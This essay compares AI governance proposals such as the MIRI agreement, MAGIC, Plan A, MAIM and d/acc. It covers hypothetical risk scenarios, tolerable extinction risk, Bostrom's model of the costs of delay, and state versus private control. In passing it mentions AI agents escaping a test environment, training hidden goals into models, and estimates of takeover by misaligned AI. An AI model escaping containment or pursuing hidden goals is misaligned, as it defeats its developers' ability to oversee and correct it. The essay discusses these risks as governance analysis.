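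Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop capability research and move the staff to alignment and products, then resume training if nobody else pauses. Even a pause of only months could be useful, because the company would gain safety work from people who would otherwise have been speeding up the race. Although the plan would not rely on AI to solve alignment, it would require a company willing to give up part of its lead.

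During a halt on new models, safety researchers could get help only from AI systems that already existed. If those systems are good enough to find flaws in other models, researchers could make progress from the start of the halt. If only much stronger systems could do this, researchers might spend a long halt working at the slow human pace that led MIRI to expect the work to take decades. Developers could investigate this now by training hidden goals into models and timing how long people take to find and remove them, with and without AI's help.

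## What remains in dispute once the facts are agreed

Experiments with hidden goals could show how hard alignment is, but two governments that accepted the results might still choose different plans. One way to find the disagreements that would survive is to fix the facts and ask which plans would then work. Three invented settings cover most of the possibilities:

- *Costly danger, quick alignment.* A dangerous system takes 10²⁸ FLOP, which would occupy a million H100s for almost eight months, and better algorithms do not reduce that. Only a few developers can afford it. If they race, they will finish in a year, but alignment takes two.
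- *Cheap danger, slow alignment.* A dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP today and a third as much each year, unless somebody slows research. Any developer's superintelligence is dangerous, and alignment takes 30 years.
- *Misuse.* Developers can control their own systems, but each new attack ability reaches criminals and terrorists six months before defenders are ready.

The verdicts below are inferences from each plan's logic, and the plans' supporters have not endorsed them. Each verdict assumes that governments adopt the plan as written and keep to it.

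| Plan | Costly danger, quick alignment | Cheap danger, slow alignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Enough, but far stricter than needed | Possibly enough, if its research ban works | Enough for new abilities, but stricter than needed |
| MAGIC | Enough, but stricter than needed | Fails within about a decade | Enough for new abilities, but stricter than needed |
| Plan A | Enough, but slower than needed | Fails unless it turns into a halt | Enough if the capability ceiling waits for defences, but stricter than needed |
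| MAIM | Possibly enough, at some risk of war | Fails once projects are too small to find | Fails, because threats do not deter terrorists |
| d/acc | Fails without a soft pause | Fails | Enough if defenders start early or developers delay release |

In the first setting, any plan that held developers back for one extra year would be enough. Amodei's programme, a milder form of pacing than Plan A, fits this setting best, provided the American lead over China covers the year or China slows down too. The MIRI agreement would ban training runs ten thousand times smaller than the dangerous one. MAIM is most likely to work here, because satellites could find a project of this size, but it would risk a war for a delay that an agreement could achieve more safely. Better defences would not contain a misaligned superintelligence, so d/acc would need Buterin's soft pause of a year or two.

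Almost every proposal fails under the second setting. After ten and a half years, 16 H100s could train the dangerous system in two weeks. After twenty years, a single H100 could do it in about ten minutes. MAGIC would lower its threshold as algorithms improved, but it has no way to find clusters that small. Plan A would publish most of the research that makes small clusters dangerous. Only the MIRI agreement tries to slow the fall in required compute. For its chip limits to last 30 years, its research ban would have to slow that fall from a factor of three per year to less than 1.5, and nobody knows whether a ban could do that.

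In the third setting, a halt works because without new models there would be no new attack abilities, though it would not recall weights people have already downloaded. Giving defenders six months with each new model before anyone else could use it would achieve the same result while giving up far less. The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which would guard dangerous weights, could provide those months, though the threat of sabotage could not.

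### Where the positions converge

Several positions would converge if the facts changed. In negotiations with China, Lifland would accept either Plan A or an indefinite halt. His colleague Larsen lists a halt, limits on countries' stocks of chips and a joint international project among the plans that might compete with Plan A. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, and MAGIC's researchers would stop if they could not prove their models safe. By their own reasoning, all of them should support something close to the MIRI agreement in the second setting. They therefore disagree with MIRI today largely about how long alignment will take and whether a halt could last that long.

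Amodei has already changed his position once because of new facts. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January he called AI an existential risk but thought slowing it was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would keep developing it. By September, the events of the summer had persuaded him to support slowing down.

The table leaves out the largest factual dispute, which is with people who reject the first two settings altogether because they do not expect superintelligence soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who don't. These two groups would still disagree if they shared the same values.

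Agreement in the first setting is less complete than it looks. Scher and colleagues might want a halt to stay in place until alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years. If researchers found a solution after two years, MIRI could still want to wait, while Amodei would presumably go ahead. Both would know the same things about alignment but disagree about how sure people must be before they proceed.

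### How much risk of extinction is tolerable

MIRI and Amodei start from fairly similar numbers. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and they cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. In a 2023 survey they mention, 38% of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

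Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, and he rejects the idea that it is fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe this, since Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if good practice and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. He complains that Amodei asserts the point more than he argues for it. Settling the factual question of whether careful work can reduce the risk would still leave open how much risk is acceptable.

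One way to decide is to set a ceiling on risk, as regulators do for nuclear power, and refuse any project above it. The other is to compare the available options and take the least dangerous. Lifland estimates a 28% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and 75% in a race. Given those estimates, somebody who compares options would choose Plan A, while somebody with a ceiling of 1% would reject both and look for a third.

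MIRI mostly argues for a ceiling on acceptable risk, but a ceiling is useful only while some option falls below it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if their proposed agreement began to fail, leaders might have to compare dangers as everyone else does, weighing the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of the leading AI companies already reason by comparison, and may think of themselves as a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or a rival chief executive. The project's members agree that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but they refuse to advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or global dictatorship because they think a good option could become available if enough people worked for it. This is a fair reply to someone choosing what to campaign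 for, but it is less useful to a company that has to decide this month whether to train its next model.

Middling estimates of the risk make the choice hardest. In a 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin told Buterin that a chance of around 10% is almost "maximally inconvenient". Wiblin would expect the benefits of faster AI to far outweigh the danger if the chance were one in 1,000, and would think it obviously crazy to carry on if it were one in two. Buterin, who then put the chance at 8–9%, compared the problem to Covid, which he said was just dangerous enough for people to argue about the right response. A virus that killed 45% of those it infected would have united everyone against it, and a mild one would have worried nobody.

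### What delay costs

Amodei's case against waiting is partly personal, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence might prevent most of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a patient whose disease will otherwise be fatal.

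In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. Superintelligence would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The inequality shows when people could expect to live longer on average, and a gamble can pass that test and still be unacceptable. At a risk of 90%, the average is high only because a one-in-ten chance of living for many centuries outweighs a nine-in-ten chance of dying immediately.

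Bostrom then considers delay, during which safety research reduces the risk while people go on dying of other causes. Unless the risk is very high and falls slowly, the best delay in his model is at most a few years. He counts only people alive now and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

The next table applies his basic assumptions to four cases and adds a column for someone who gives future generations full weight. That column assumes that the future is so long that a delay does no harm in itself, but that each year there is a 0.1% chance that something other than AI ends that future.

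| Risk if launched today | Yearly fall in that risk | Best delay for people alive now | Best delay if future generations count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A tenth | None | 22 years |
| 10% | Half | 19 months | 6 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 9 years | 38 years |
| 50% | Half | 4 years | 8 years |

With each additional year of waiting, about 2.5% of people alive now lose their chance of a very long life, so waiting another year is worthwhile for people alive now only if it reduces the AI risk by roughly that much. If future generations count too, a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points is enough. In the first row, two people who agree about the danger and the pace of safety research disagree by 22 years about how long to wait.

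Other values change the result too. According to Bostrom, people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them. Giving priority to the worst-off shortens the wait. His model leaves out that many living people want their children or humanity to outlast them, even if they must sacrifice something for it. In a footnote, he cites his 2003 finding that very long delays can be best if future people count and the delay reduces the risk of extinction.

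Bostrom's argument implies that Olle Haggstrom, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, should gain more than most people from faster AI development, because he has less time left to wait for a cure for ageing. But he finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. His objection seems to rest at least partly on a higher estimate of the danger, so the dispute is about facts as well as values.

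Bostrom often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. MIRI wants to stop earlier, before anyone has trained a dangerous system. The wiser choice depends on whether developers can safely keep such a system unused for months. Agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July, which is a reason to doubt that developers can.

The harm done by delay also depends on what a plan delays. The MIRI agreement would let researchers keep using AI for drug discovery and medical diagnosis. Under Plan A, poverty and disease could still end within a decade, according to Astral Codex Ten. Alexander contrasts an uncontrolled race that ends in disaster in 2033 with cancer cures in 2035. In the scenario, a payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. If these disputed forecasts are even roughly right, the delay under Plan A would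 lead to far fewer than 62 million deaths a year, because expert-level AI would do much of the medical work that Bostrom hopes for.

Buterin has a more general reason to dislike delay. He told 80,000 Hours that life in Germany was significantly better in 1955 than in 1930, and that the long-run gains from technology have outweighed even the worst wars and famines. This is a good argument against slowing most inventions, but the example is weak evidence about a technology that could cause extinction.

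### Whether an authoritarian lead is worse than a slower world

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Amodei adds that if careful developers don't build the technology, they may leave it to authoritarian powers. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it. They are right by definition if no one can control it, since an American superintelligence would then be as deadly as a Chinese one. But if the winner could control its system, it could use the system as it liked, so its values would matter.

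Suppose racing carries a 20% chance of extinction and a 5% chance that China dominates the world. If the United States slows down alone, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, but the chance of Chinese domination rises to 20%. Compared with slowing down, racing therefore lowers the chance of domination by 15 percentage points and raises the chance of extinction by 10. Racing is the better choice only for someone who thinks domination is more than two-thirds as bad as extinction.

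Few people state their own ratio, but their plans give some indication of it. Someone who would race on these odds must think that a world under permanent dictatorship has lost most of its value. Someone who would slow down may hope that even a dictatorship will eventually reform or collapse, though a superintelligence working for the dictator might prevent that. A deal that also bound China could lower both risks, so the choice between racing and slowing down is unavoidable only if diplomacy fails.

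It is also unclear how likely domination would be. Stefan Bauschard, a critic of the idea of an AI race, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, given that factories, energy and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. These objections weaken the case for racing to stay a few months ahead, but they matter less if automated research could turn those months into an overwhelming advantage.

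Some critics object to leadership by a coalition of democracies because of the people it leaves out. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, its governance must extend beyond one coalition. It wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification, and the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to have a central part in setting testing standards. Supporters of the coalition can answer that a small group would act sooner, which may well be true, but countries with no vote would still bear part of the risk if the group made a mistake.

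### Whether state or private control is more dangerous

To enforce a halt, governments would have to watch chips, training runs and researchers, and they could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they think private control of an obedient superintelligence would be much more likely than such surveillance to end in permanent tyranny. A halt would give societies time to create institutions that could prevent that outcome.

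Scher and colleagues also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These precedents show that such powers can exist in a democracy, but they are less reassuring about a ban that must last for decades and cover research that needs only a few chips. Astral Codex Ten warns that completely stopping improvements in chips and algorithms could require measures that look authoritarian, which is one reason Plan A is designed to finish before they become necessary.

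Buterin fears a totalitarian world government as well as a misaligned AI. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that an organisation powerful enough to prevent a misaligned AI could itself become an inescapable Big Brother. He therefore wants many people and groups to keep the means to protect themselves. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025) reports that when US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin said governments and engineers should instead build an emergency pause button. He admits that persuading the world to adopt one would be hard, but Bitcoinist quotes him as preferring the "hard work of actually trying to cooperate" to trusting one major power to dominate the rest.

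The facts affect how dangerous decentralisation is. If the threat is misuse, spreading power widely adds some danger, but good defences can limit it. If any developer could cause extinction, each additional developer raises that risk. Buterin could consistently support a halt in that case, though he would want the power to enforce it divided among several bodies.

MacAskill's design for Forethought is meant to provide the advantages of a monopoly without a single ruler. A monopoly would be able to slow down, and he thinks even a few months' delay could be hugely valuable. He argues that a coalition of democracies would be safer than a single democracy because each member fears the others and will demand checks on their power. He also thinks few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so it is very unlikely that a majority of them would.

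Suppose each of the nine founding members has an independent 10% chance of having a leader with such ambitions. One country acting alone would have a 10% chance of being dangerous, while the chance that at least five of the nine had such leaders would be less than 0.1%. However, this added protection applies only to the major decisions that need six founders, and it shrinks if authoritarian movements spread between democracies.

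Forethought's draft treaty would also make the arrangement temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. The deadline limits how long the founders can rule by default, though by then they might have a superintelligence to help them negotiate.

Private control worries people who disagree about much else. The AI Futures Project fears that one person or a tiny group could have the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but does not think the companies should therefore set the pace themselves. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race in September, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei's plan partly addresses this concern,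 since he wants outside evaluators and a government that can block dangerous models, but companies would still build and own the most powerful systems.

The two dangers differ in how easily people could correct a mistake. In a democracy, voters can elect a government that repeals an inspection law or closes an agency, but nobody could take a superintelligence away from an owner who refused to give it up. This difference favours MIRI's answer in countries with working elections. In China, which any effective halt would have to include, the same inspections would strengthen a government that voters cannot remove.
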